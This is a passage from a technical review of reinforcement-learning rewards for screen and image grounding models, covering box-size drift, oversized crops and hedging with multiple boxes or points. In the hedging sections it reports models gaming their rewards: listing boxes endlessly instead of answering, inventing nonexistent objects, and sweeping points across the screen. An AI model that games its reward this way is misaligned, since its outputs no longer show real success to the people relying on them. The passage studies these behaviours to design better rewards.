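The comparison uses one small model and 900 training examples, and Zhou and colleagues report no repeat runs. They argue that the model's strong performance after training on so little data makes their analysis reliable. Strong performance shows that the training worked, but a second run could produce a different drift in box size.

Repeat runs matter because accuracy varies considerably by chance. Yuan and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and eight rollouts per example, using three random seeds for each reward. With a reward for clicks inside the target box, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 ranged from 80.0% to 81.3%. With a reward that also accepted equivalent elements, such as a second link to the same page, it ranged from 78.8% to 81.4%. The second reward did statistically significantly better than the first with one seed and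 significantly worse with another.

Yuan and colleagues examined 29 recent grounding papers and found none that reported run-to-run variation on ScreenSpot-v2. The typical gap between a new model and the best earlier model of its size was 1.15 points, which is less than changing the random seed can produce.

The drift in box size is probably more robust than a small difference in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues saw box size drift in opposite directions under the two rewards during training, as the formulas predict. However, as far as the paper reports, they did only one run per reward, so chance could have affected how far the boxes drifted.

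The evidence that boxes became smaller or larger than their targets is weaker than the evidence that they shrank or grew, and consists mainly of the two illustrated cases. The late fall in IoU under the centre-hit reward gives some indirect support, as does the team's observation that adding the size reward brought predicted boxes closer to the targets' size. The average ratio of predicted to target size would have been direct evidence.

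Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on GRPO and did not fully explore the effects of data, model design and training settings. Training settings can matter as much as the reward. In *GuirlVG*, Kang and colleagues trained a point-predicting model with a hit reward and found that raising the number of rollouts from six to eight lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot from 87.4% to 83.9%. That drop is about twice the difference they found between a point-hit reward and a box-overlap reward. In another test, lowering the drift penalty from 0.04 to 0.0001 raised accuracy from 83.4% to 85.6%, while removing it entirely gave 84.7%.

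### Later comparisons

As of early December 2026, no published replication appears to track predicted box size under both rewards. Later papers compare click accuracy instead, so they can test only part of the result.

*GUI-G²* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL trained to output boxes. On ScreenSpot-v2, accuracy was 87.4% with a centre-hit reward, 85.8% with a reward for an IoU above 0.5, and 86.5% with both. This order agrees with the accuracy results in *GUI-G1*, and because all three models output boxes, output format can't explain the differences. However, the 1.6-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is within the variation between seeds that Yuan and colleagues measured for a smaller model. Under one of their rewards, that variation reached 2.6 points.

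It is also unclear whether the centre-hit reward improved accuracy in this case, because two measurements of the untrained model disagree. Tang and colleagues list it at 88.8%, which is higher than all three trained versions. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.5%. Against that lower baseline, the centre-hit reward helped slightly and the thresholded overlap reward did slight harm, as in *GUI-G1*. The two baselines differ by more than the results under the different rewards do.

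The results of Kang and colleagues conflict more clearly with *GUI-G1*. Their model scored 72.6% on ScreenSpot before training and 81.6% after being trained to output boxes with a continuous IoU reward, so an overlap reward does not always lower click accuracy. Differences from the *GUI-G1* set-up might explain the conflict. Kang and colleagues asked the model to reason before answering, rewarded it for following the answer format, trained only a small set of added weights and penalised drift from the original model. Some of their gain may have come from learning the format, and the drift penalty may have limited any growth in the boxes.

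GUI-G1 reports a higher score from rewarding hits by a predicted point. This fits the view that a hit reward trains clicks better than an overlap reward, but the model's output also changed from a box to a point. Without a run that rewarded hits by the centre of a box, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes another GUI model, for which graded rewards performed about as well as a simple reward for a point inside the target box, so the team kept the simple one. Because the model outputs points, this result does not show how either kind of reward affects box size.

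Du and colleagues devised a reward that should make boxes shrink even though it uses no target boxes at all. The model samples several boxes for the same instruction, and each pixel gets one vote from every box that covers it. The reward for box $P$ is the average number of votes inside it, divided by the highest number of votes anywhere on the screen:

$$R(P) = \frac{1}{|P| \cdot v_{\max}} \sum_{(x,y) \in P} v_{x,y}$$

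Suppose four boxes for the Delete button have the correct height and left edge, but widths of 40, 80, 100 and 160 pixels. All four cover the first 40 pixels, so every pixel in the narrowest box has four votes, and that box gets the full reward of 1. The wider boxes get 0.875, 0.80 and 0.59. The box that fits the button exactly therefore scores lower than one that covers less than half of it. Whenever the sampled boxes lie inside one another, the smallest scores highest, because larger boxes include pixels with fewer votes.

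This pressure is stronger than under a centre-hit reward, where the boxes stop shrinking once they all hit. Here, a narrower box still scores higher as long as the samples differ in size. Du and colleagues write that their reward encourages "more concentrated regions", and they had to sample more randomly after training to get enough variety. "Concentrated" could mean smaller boxes, closer agreement between them, or both, and the accuracy results don't show which. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 80.1% to 85.1% after training on the test screenshots without their annotations. If the boxes did shrink, click accuracy did not fall, which would match the centre-hit result in *GUI-G1*.

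*Ground-R1* (2025) describes a different size effect under GRPO in models that point to regions of a photograph as evidence while answering a question. It reports that large regions dominate the training rewards, so the model learns too little from small but important ones. This result does not show that the box around a given object becomes larger during training.

To avoid the conflict that Zhou and colleagues studied, several newer systems have the model output a click separately from a box, as Pei and colleagues do in *AdaZoom-GUI*. *GUI-C²* likewise uses a hit reward for the click and an overlap reward for the box. *BiGrounder* (2026) chooses the reward by task, using a hit reward when the answer is a point and a combination of IoU and another geometric score when it is a box. The boxes in *GUI-G1* shrank when they were trained on centre hits alone, which none of these newer systems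 does.

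## Oversized crops in models that zoom in

In *GUI-G1* the predicted box was the model's answer, but other models draw a box as an intermediate step. They look at a whole image, choose a region, receive it as a crop and then answer a question. Suppose the question asks for the name on a school sign in a street photograph. The lettering may be too small to read in the version of the photograph that the model first receives. The model writes the corners of a box around the sign, a program cuts that region out of the original file, and the model reads the name from the crop.

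Developers often train such models on the answer alone, because questions with known answers are easier to collect than boxes around the evidence. The box then affects the reward only by making a correct answer more or less likely. Let $E$ be the region that holds the evidence, $q_1$ the chance of a correct answer when the crop $P$ contains it, and $q_0$ the chance when it does not. The expected reward is

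$$q_0 + (q_1 - q_0)\,\mathbf{1}[\,E \subseteq P\,].$$

This is a containment reward with some noise, so a larger crop never scores lower as long as $q_1$ stays the same. But $q_1$ may fall as the crop grows, and how fast it falls depends largely on how the program delivers the crop. If the program scales every crop to the same size, a larger crop leaves fewer pixels for the sign. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off, in which a broad view keeps the context but loses fine detail. If the program returns the crop at its original resolution, the trade-off mostly disappears, because the sign stays legible however much of the street the crop includes.

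### Sharp crops from a blurred image

*DeepEyes* (2025) describes an early model of this kind, which earned a bonus for cropping if its answer was also correct. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that the model made little use of its crops. On V\*, a set of questions about details in large photographs, replacing the crops with random noise lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%, and replacing them with crops cut from the correct boxes raised it only to 87.5%. The model had trained on full images as sharp as the crops, so the crops added no detail.

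Zhao and colleagues therefore blurred each full training image by shrinking it step by step until the model's answer changed. They trained on that smaller version but still took the crops from the original file. After this first stage of training, the crops mattered more. Substituting correct crops or noise shifted accuracy on V\* by 11.0 points, compared with 3.2 for a baseline model trained without the blur.

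The blur also encouraged larger boxes, because enlarging the crop replaces blurred pixels with sharp ones. Zhao and colleagues report that the answer reward led the model to draw progressively larger boxes. They added a second stage that rewarded accurate boxes on 256 hand-annotated examples. The table gives accuracy and IoU, in percent, for the baseline and after each stage. HR-Bench, another test on very large images, has an 8K version and a 4K version cropped from the 8K images.

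| Questions | Accuracy: baseline | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | IoU: baseline | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\*, attributes | 72.2 | 80.0 | 82.6 | 39.1 | 25.7 | 37.4 |
| V\*, spatial relations | 72.4 | 75.0 | 77.6 | 30.3 | 21.0 | 30.8 |
| HR-Bench 8K, one object | 65.2 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 34.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K, several objects | 56.8 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 44.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K, one object | 75.0 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 30.3 | 32.3 | 37.8 |
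| HR-Bench 4K, several objects | 60.8 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 51.0 |

On the attribute questions in V\*, such as the colour of an object, the first stage raised accuracy by 7.8 points while IoU fell by 13.4. On HR-Bench, IoU rose slightly in three of the four groups and fell by 0.8 points in the fourth. If blurring always led to oversized crops, IoU should have dropped on HR-Bench too, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain why it didn't.

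A low IoU can also come from misplaced boxes. The paper's supplement instead explains the baseline's higher IoU during training by saying that boxes are easier to place on a sharp image. It plots box area only for the second stage, so readers have to infer the growth in the first stage.

The training curves do support that inference. During the first stage, IoU stayed roughly level while the crops covered a growing share of the target. Let $c$ be the covered share and $k$ the crop's area divided by the target's. Then

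$$\text{IoU} = \frac{c}{k + 1 - c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = c\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{IoU}}\right) - 1.$$

If IoU stays at 0.25 while coverage rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the crop must grow from two to three times the target's area. Averages over many crops need not follow the formula exactly, but more coverage at the same IoU points to larger crops. The baseline's coverage showed no such rise, which suggests that the blur, not the answer reward alone, caused it.

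The boxes also seem to have stopped growing. In the second stage, Zhao and colleagues continued one run without the reward for accurate boxes, and its box area stayed about constant. A containment reward would also make box area level off in this way.

An answer-only reward can also improve boxes. In *Perceive-to-Reason*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw boxes while a frozen copy of it answered the question from the crops and the marked image. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. IoU on V\* and the rate at which box centres landed on the target both rose steadily, and neither is likely to rise if boxes grow unchecked. The set-up gave the model less reason to enlarge its boxes. It used no deliberate blur, the prompt asked for boxes around the objects named in the question, and a small penalty, which Zhao and colleagues did not use, discouraged drift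 from the original model.

### A reward for complete but tight crops

For the second stage, annotators drew nested target boxes. The smallest, $B_1$, held only what the question required, such as the words on a school sign, and a larger one might hold the whole sign. The main reward is the best IoU with any of these boxes, on one condition:

$$r_{\text{IoU}} = \begin{cases} \max_i \text{IoU}(P, B_i) & \text{if } \dfrac{|P \cap B_1|}{|B_1|} > 0.9 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

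Zhao and colleagues added the condition because they expected plain IoU to make boxes so tight that they would cut off part of the evidence. In *GUI-G1*, an overlap reward made boxes larger. That result is compatible with their expectation because Zhao and colleagues' crops started out too large. Shrinking them raised IoU, but could easily cut off a letter at the edge of the text.

Suppose the words cover 10,000 square pixels and the sign 100,000. A crop that holds 85% of the words and nothing else has an IoU of 0.85 with the words but earns nothing. A crop that exactly fits either the words or the sign earns 1. A crop of about 31,600 square pixels that contains the words and lies inside the sign earns only 0.32, because it fits neither. A larger crop can therefore earn the full reward if annotators marked the extra context.

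The condition has a cost. On a difficult image, every rollout may cover less than 90% of the words, and then all of them score zero. A second term still distinguishes between such crops:

$$r_{L1} = 1 - \min_i d(P, B_i),$$

where $d$ is the normalised distance between the corners of the two boxes. The box reward is a weighted average of the two terms. Without the corner term, the second stage lowered accuracy on V\* from 78.0% to 76.4%. With it, accuracy rose to 80.6%. On the 8K images the corner term made little difference (72.1% with it and 72.7% without).

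In a separate comparison on the 8K images, dropping the 90% condition lowered both accuracy and IoU. During the full second stage, the crops shrank while covering moderately more of the target, so the model was mostly trimming background.

### Large regions in Ground-R1

The third version of *Ground-R1*, from February 2026, attributes oversized regions to the training algorithm, an argument the first version did not include. Its model draws a box and then answers from the full image and the crop. During training, the model samples four boxes per question and two answers per box, and receives rewards for correct answers in the right format.

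*Ground-R1* groups the sampled regions by their share of the image, with cut-offs at 10% and 30%, and plots each group's average reward under plain GRPO. The group with the largest regions consistently had the highest average reward. The paper concludes that small regions receive negative advantages, so training suppresses them and the model learns to favour large, conspicuous objects.

That conclusion requires a comparison within each question, which the plot does not provide. For example, one question might concern a bus that fills the photograph, where all eight attempts use a large region and most succeed. Another might concern a distant number plate, where all eight use a small region and most fail. Large regions then receive higher rewards on average, but GRPO subtracts each question's own mean, so neither size gains an advantage. GRPO favours large regions only when they do better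 than small ones on the same question, which can happen simply because the small ones missed the evidence.

The proposed remedy, scale relative policy optimization (SRPO), sorts the attempts at a question into three bins by area and gives each attempt an advantage with two parts. The first part compares the attempt's reward with the mean and standard deviation of its bin. For the second, SRPO gives an extra reward of 1 to every attempt in the bin with the highest mean reward, then normalises these extra rewards across all the attempts.

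Suppose two of the four boxes cover 70% of the image and two cover 10%. The large boxes lead to three correct answers out of four and the small ones to one out of four. The advantages are:

| Attempt | Number | GRPO | SRPO, within bin | SRPO, between bins | SRPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box, correct | 3 | +1 | +0.58 | +1 | +1.58 |
| Large box, wrong | 1 | −1 | −1.73 | +1 | −0.73 |
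| Small box, correct | 1 | +1 | +1.73 | −1 | +0.73 |
| Small box, wrong | 3 | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 |

The within-bin part removes the preference for size because its advantages add up to zero for each kind of box. It gives the largest advantage to the one small box that led to a correct answer. The between-bin part then restores the preference for large boxes. The advantages for the four attempts with large boxes add up to +2 under GRPO and +4 under SRPO, so in this example SRPO favours large boxes more strongly than GRPO, the method it replaces.

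The bins are also coarse. They divide the image area into equal thirds, so crops covering 1% and 30% of the image share a bin. If all the attempts at a question fall into the lowest bin, as they often should when the evidence is tiny, the between-bin part is zero and SRPO gives the same advantages as GRPO.

SRPO nevertheless did somewhat better than GRPO in the experiments, scoring 87.4% on V\* against 85.3% and gaining 1.2 and 1.8 points on the two versions of HR-Bench. Its boxes also had a higher IoU, especially after about 600 training steps. But the within-bin part alone scored 81.7% on V\* and the between-bin part alone 81.2%, both well below plain GRPO. If bias towards large regions had been the main problem, comparing regions of similar size should have helped by itself. The results therefore support the full method more strongly than the explanation for it.

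### A bonus that broad crops can earn

Yao and colleagues, whose model inspects crops of a screenshot before it clicks, had the opposite concern. For a small button, a useful crop that includes some surroundings has a very low IoU, so a reward based on overlap alone would hardly register it. They score each crop $P$ as

$$Q = 0.6\,\text{IoU}(P, B) + 0.4\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,c(B) \in P\,]$$

and add a bonus of 0.2 if the final click is correct, the target fills less than 5% of the screenshot, and the best crop reaches $Q \ge 0.2$. Any crop that contains the target's centre scores at least 0.4, so even a crop of the whole screenshot qualifies.

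A separate reward favours tighter crops. It equals the best IoU among the crops minus 0.05 for each crop made, with further deductions for near-identical crops and for a last crop that fits worse than the first. It cannot fall below zero, it requires a correct click, and it enters the total with a weight of 0.3. For the Delete button in the mail example, a single crop would earn:

| Crop | IoU | Overlap part | Bonus | Total |
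|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 40 | 1 | 0.285 | 0.2 | 0.485 |
| 200 × 80 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| 400 × 300 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 × 800 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The offset works only for fairly tight crops. Once a crop exceeds 20 times the target's area, its IoU is below 0.05, so the deduction for making the crop cancels the overlap part of the reward, and enlarging the crop further doesn't lower the reward. For a target of average size in ScreenSpot-Pro, this happens once the crop covers more than 1.4% of the screenshot.

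Beyond that point, the crop tool discourages very large crops. It enlarges each side of a crop up to four times but returns at most 4 million pixels. Each side is therefore enlarged four times for a crop of 500 by 500 pixels, twice for one of 1,000 by 1,000, and not at all for one of 2,000 by 2,000. A model that crops too broadly may misplace its click as a result, and would then lose both the bonus and the much larger reward for a correct click.

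Adding the bonus to the overlap-based reward raised accuracy from 79.25% to 79.70% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 41.63% to 43.26% on PerceptionBench, which contains questions about other kinds of images. Yao and colleagues did not test the bonus without the overlap-based reward or report crop sizes, so their results do not show whether the bonus made crops broader.

### A lower price for background

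Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, make crops cheap to enlarge on purpose. They argue that extra background in a crop does far less harm than a missing target. Their model can zoom, rotate, flip and draw on images, and its first training stage scores only how well it uses these tools. For zooming, they modify the F1 score, a standard measure of overlap:

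$$\text{ModF1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w_{fp}\,FP + w_{fn}\,FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the target area inside the crop, $FP$ is the background inside the crop, and $FN$ is the target area outside it. The standard F1 score sets both weights to 1. Dong and colleagues keep $w_{fn} = 1$ but lower the background weight, $w_{fp}$, to 0.1.

Take a crop that contains the whole target and has ten times its area. With the target's area set to 1, $TP = 1$, $FP = 9$ and $FN = 0$, so

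$$\text{F1} = \frac{2}{2 + 9} \approx 0.18, \qquad \text{ModF1} = \frac{2}{2 + 0.1 \times 9} \approx 0.69.$$

A crop that contains half of the target and no background scores 0.67 under both measures. Its standard score is much higher than that of the crop that is ten times too large, while its modified score is slightly lower. The modified score ranks the two crops better for someone trying to read a sign, since half a name may be useless.

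Unlike a containment reward, the modified F1 score falls whenever a crop includes more background. A crop with 100 times the target's area scores 0.17. But when the location is uncertain, the modified score allows much more oversizing than IoU. In the one-dimensional example above, the best length is about 2.7 times the target's under the modified score, compared with about 1.6 times under IoU.

The implementation details also list an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the zoom reward but don't specify where it applies. If a crop had to reach that threshold to get any reward, the tenfold crop would get none, and the low weight would matter much less.

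Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of visual search, from 42.9% to 46.3%. It also raised the average number of tool calls from 2.13 to 3.20. Dong and colleagues interpret the additional calls as greater willingness to explore. The accuracy gain may therefore come from more tool calls rather than larger crops, but they do not report crop sizes.

### When a large crop is a fault

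A broad crop is sensible when the model can refine it. Dong and colleagues' model can take up to ten turns and can crop its own crops. Half of its zoom reward depends on the best crop in the whole attempt, so a broad first crop doesn't lower that half of the reward if a later crop fits better. A model that gets only one crop may still include a margin of background when it is unsure where the sign is, to avoid missing the sign altogether.

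Some questions also need the surroundings. To say whether a chair is to the left or right of a road, the model has to see both. In Zhao and colleagues' results, tighter crops in the second stage came with higher accuracy in five of the six groups of questions. In the sixth, which covered several objects in 8K images, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.8%. A fall that small may be chance, but a tight crop might leave out something relevant to these questions.

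The clearest drawback of a large crop is the extra computation. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptVision* that Qwen2.5-VL turns an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels into 2,678 visual tokens, the units it processes, or about one token for every 780 pixels. At original resolution, a crop of 280 by 280 pixels therefore takes about 100 tokens, and one with ten times the area takes about 1,000. Zhao and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for the entire blurred image in most of their tests, so adding one oversized crop could roughly double the number of tokens the model processes.

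Lin and colleagues start from a low-resolution image to save tokens, so they treat a needlessly large crop as a failure even if the answer is right. They compare each successful crop with the average area of the successful crops for the same question. A crop 50% larger than that average loses 1 point, which cancels the point it earned for showing relevant content. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) also aims to save computation and penalises the model according to the share of the image it crops. However, it penalises missing a needed crop more than making an unnecessary one.

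A large crop can also lower accuracy when the tool limits the size of the returned image. Yao and colleagues took the crops their trained model had chosen and had it answer again without the enlargement. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 68.8%, compared with 81.15% in the original run. Part of the 12-point drop may come from editing the record of an earlier run, but its size suggests that magnification matters a great deal. Under such a limit, a crop that is too broad is magnified less and loses some of that benefit.

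Some systems present the crop as the evidence for the answer. A box around half a street does not show which sign the model read, even if the answer is correct. *CodeV* (2025), which aims for visual reasoning that is faithful to the image, uses a judge model to score each crop. The judge typically gives a low score to very large or cluttered crops in which the target is barely visible. Its score has less weight in the reward than the correctness of the answer, so a model that answers better with broad crops could still earn more reward by using them.

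## Hedging with many boxes or points

If only a model's best answer counts, it can also hedge in the mail example by drawing a separate box around each of the two Delete buttons. This guarantees a hit even though the model hasn't identified which button is correct.

### What another guess is worth

Suppose that a list of guesses earns 1 if any of them hits the target, and that each guess independently hits with probability $p$. All $n$ guesses miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected reward is

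$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.3$, this gives 0.30 for one guess, 0.76 for four and 0.94 for eight, even though each individual guess is no more likely to be correct.

The usual remedy is a precision term. Recall is the share of targets that the model finds, and precision is the share of its guesses that are correct. With a single target, recall is the same as the any-hit reward. If only one guess can get credit for the target, a successful list of $n$ guesses has a precision of $1/n$. The effect depends on how the reward combines the two terms, for example by averaging them or by using F1, which here equals $2/(n+1)$ for a successful list. The expected values for $p = 0.3$ are:

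| Guesses | Recall (any hit) | Precision | Average of the two | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Averaging slows the growth in reward but doesn't stop it, so eight guesses still beat one. F1 is highest for two guesses.

F1 has a simple rule for when another guess pays. Let $m$ be the number of targets, $n$ the number of guesses and $S$ the total credit for correct guesses. Precision is $S/n$ and recall is $S/m$, which gives

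$$\text{F1} = \frac{2S}{m+n}.$$

An extra guess raises the expected F1 only if it adds more expected credit than half the current expected F1. If the two Delete buttons have probabilities of 60% and 40%, boxing only the more likely one gives an expected F1 of 0.6. A second box adds 0.4 in expected credit, which is more than 0.3, so boxing both buttons is still better, with an expected F1 of 0.67. *GroundAnything* (2026) uses an F1 reward of this form, with IoU as the credit, and combines it with a stricter reward that also scores the number of boxes and penalises duplicates.

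### Boxes instead of an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, saw a model hedge in this way during training. Their model, TreeVGR, has 7 billion parameters. It writes boxes around the relevant objects as part of its reasoning and then answers a question about the photograph. The reward adds up to 1 point each for a correct answer, the right format and accurate boxes. For predicted boxes $P_1, \ldots, P_n$ and target boxes $B_1, \ldots, B_m$, the box reward is the average of these two terms:

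$$
R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_i \text{IoU}(P_i, B_k), \qquad
R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \text{IoU}(P_i, B_k).
$$

With recall alone, an extra box can never lower the box reward. Wang and colleagues report that the model tended to list all possible boxes, and its responses grew rapidly longer. They added the precision term to stop this. The table gives results in percent on TreeBench, their test of 405 questions about mostly small objects in crowded scenes:

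| Box reward in training | Correct answers | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 27.2 |
| Recall only | 0.0 | 78.3 |
| Precision only | 45.4 | 20.6 |
| Recall and precision | 50.4 | 44.0 |

The model trained on recall alone answered no questions correctly because it kept listing boxes and never reached an answer. Its average IoU was still the highest of the four, which suggests that the test's IoU measure also counts only the best boxes. A model can raise its precision by leaving out difficult targets, and the model trained on precision alone usually boxed only some of the relevant objects.

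The recall reward explains why the lists grew, but not fully why the model stopped answering. A response without an answer loses the point for correctness, and apparently the one for format too, while better boxes can add at most 1 point. The model may have stopped answering because GRPO only compares rollouts for the same question. Once every rollout in a group runs out of space before answering, they all lose the same points, so only differences in recall still affect training. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

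Their precision term also leaves a loophole, because several predictions can get credit for the same target. If the model draws two boxes for a single target, one with an IoU of 0.9 and a stray one with an IoU of 0, precision is 0.45. Four more copies of the good box raise it to 0.75, although they add no information. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) criticises this kind of scoring and matches each target to a single prediction instead, so extra copies count as errors. In the example, the copies would then lower precision to 0.15.

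### Invented objects

One-to-one matching doesn't prevent hedging if the reward ignores unmatched boxes. *SpatialThinker* (Batra, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer multiple-choice questions, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Before answering, the model lists objects with their boxes and describes how they relate. The training program pairs these objects with the annotated ones by position and name, then averages a variant of IoU over the pairs. A longer list gives the program more boxes to choose from, and the unpaired boxes don't lower this average.

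The model responded by listing many objects that weren't in the image, some of whose boxes matched targets by chance. Batra and colleagues then changed the reward and the training data in stages, with these results on their validation questions:

| Training | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Format and answer rewards only | 74.9 |
| Box reward added | 23.7 |
| Count reward added | 61.7 |
| Box reward only for correct answers, and only relevant objects annotated | 76.3 |
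| Unreliable questions removed from the data | 87.9 |

The questions have four options, with the correct ones spread evenly among them, so 23.7% is about what random guessing would achieve.

For $n$ listed objects and $m$ annotated ones, the object part of the count reward is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|n-m|}{\max(m,1)}\right).$$

With two annotated objects, a list of two boxes earns 1 and a list of three earns 0.5. Lists of four and forty both earn 0, so this term discourages a few extra boxes but doesn't penalize a very long list more than a list of four. A similar term counts the relations between objects.

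The count reward restored most of the lost accuracy. Batra and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to annotations that covered the whole scene and so encouraged exhaustive descriptions. A count reward based on the same annotations would presumably worsen this problem, because the correct count would be high.

In the next stage, they kept only the annotated objects relevant to the question and gave the box reward only when the answer was correct, so a response whose extra boxes led to a wrong answer got no box reward. Accuracy rose to 76.3%, only 1.4 points above training without any box reward. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Most of the later improvement came from better data.

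Other systems make the number of boxes part of the matching score. *VideoSeg-R1* (2025), which trains a model to outline objects in videos, gives each matched pair with an IoU above 0.5 a reward of 1 divided by the larger of the two counts, $n$ and $m$. With two targets, two good boxes earn a total of 1, but the same two boxes in a list of ten earn only 0.2. *Artemis* (2025) multiplies its object-detection reward by one penalty for the wrong number of boxes and another for missed targets. Such penalties make sense in detection because models trained on a standard detection score have also produced many redundant boxes.

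### When extra boxes may be useful

A penalty on unmatched boxes assumes that the annotations are complete. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) avoids such a penalty for this reason. Its model attaches boxes or points to the objects it mentions while reasoning, and some of those objects may be useful evidence that the annotations omit. For example, the annotations for a question about a car may list the car and an entrance as targets, while the model also uses a nearby sign. The box or point for the sign neither raises nor lowers the reward.

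Zhang and colleagues set a fixed cap on the number of tags to prevent the model from producing too many. They don't report its value or compare training with and without it, so the cap doesn't show that the model hedged. Questions in their training data have an average of 3.6 annotated objects.

Their scoring removes some of the incentive to hedge. If several tags refer to the same annotated object, only the first counts, so the model can't try again with a second tag. A single tag may contain several points, for example one for each bird in a flock, but F1 penalises surplus points. Three correct points for three birds give an F1 of 1, and adding three misses lowers it to 0.67. The model can still gain by tagging many different objects in case the annotations include them, but the cap limits this.

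### Several points on purpose

In GUI grounding, each instruction usually has one target, so the simplest protection against hedging is to accept only one point or box. *InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model give several points during training, to correct mistakes about which element an instruction means. In the paper's example, the instruction is to use the camera to search for an object, and the correct icon is Google Lens. A model confident in the ordinary Camera icon may choose it in every rollout. All rollouts then get the same reward, so training can't correct the mistake.

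More rollouts help little. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the team's 3-billion-parameter model trained on single points found the target at least once in four attempts on 43.5% of the instructions, compared with about 40% for one attempt. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the four would hit the target about 87% of the time. The model evidently repeats its mistakes across attempts, whereas when it lists several points in a single response, it can take its earlier guesses into account.

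Let $n$ be the number of points in the list and $k$ the position of the first correct one. The reward, apart from a point for correct format, is

$$
R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{nk}} & \text{if any point hits the target} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{n} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Liu and colleagues derive this from a ratio of usefulness to cost. Usefulness is 1 for a hit and −1 for a miss. Cost is the geometric mean of the number of points proposed and the number that someone would have to check, which is $k$ after a hit and $n$ after a complete miss. The resulting rewards are:

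| Points listed | First point correct | Second point correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | −1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.25 | −0.13 |

A model does best to give one point when it knows the target, and to put the most likely point first when it lists several. But when the model is unsure, hedging can have a higher expected reward. With the two Delete buttons at 60% and 40%, choosing the more likely one has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Listing both, with the more likely one first, has an expected reward of 0.62. The model should choose a single button only if it is more than 84% sure.

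The treatment of failures also favors hedging. A failure scores −1 divided by the cost, so when the model can't find the target, eight wrong points lose only an eighth as much as one. Liu and colleagues intend this to encourage wider exploration after failures, but it also rewards adding more points when none are likely to hit.

### The penalty for points on a line

Another rule sets $R$ to −1 if any three points lie almost on a straight line, even if one of them is correct. Liu and colleagues added it to discourage the model from placing points in a line across the screen instead of choosing plausible elements.

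They tested each part of the method on ScreenSpot-Pro. The first two result columns for each model show how often the first point was correct and how often any point was, in percent:

| Training | 3B: first | 3B: any | 3B: points | 7B: first | 7B: any | 7B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.2 | 52.0 | 2.1 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 2.0 |
| Single point | 40.4 | – | 1.0 | 46.5 | – | 1.0 |
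| Several points, simpler reward | 38.4 | 42.1 | 1.9 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 1.9 |
| No rank $k$ in the reward | 38.1 | 47.6 | 2.5 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 1.9 |
| No line penalty | 35.3 | 44.1 | 6.6 | 37.0 | 43.8 | 8.2 |

With the simpler reward, both models did worse when trained to give several points than when trained to give one. Liu and colleagues say that without $k$, the model often finds the target but fails to rank it first. The smaller model's results support this, since the gap between "any" and "first" grew from 6.8 to 9.5 points. In the larger model, the gap barely changed, from 6.1 to 6.5, so its lower accuracy must have come mainly from finding fewer targets.

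Without the line penalty, the models listed three to four times as many points but hit the target less often. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The paper doesn't report where the extra points lay, so it doesn't establish that they swept across the screen. They could have formed lines, clusters or no pattern at all.

The penalty may have worked largely by limiting list length. One or two points can never trigger it. Four points contain 4 groups of three and eight points contain 56, so a long list is likely to include three points that nearly line up, even without a deliberate sweep. Interface elements also tend to sit in rows and columns, so a model that lists three plausible icons from the same toolbar can get −1 for a sensible search. Both fully trained models list about two points on average, which fits this explanation. Comparing the penalty with a simple cap of two points would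 test it, but Liu and colleagues didn't do this.

*Measure Twice, Click Once* (2026) also asks for several points and discourages placing them on a line, but it uses a graded reward for how widely the points spread. The reward is low when the points cluster or lie on a line.

### Exploration in training, hedging in use

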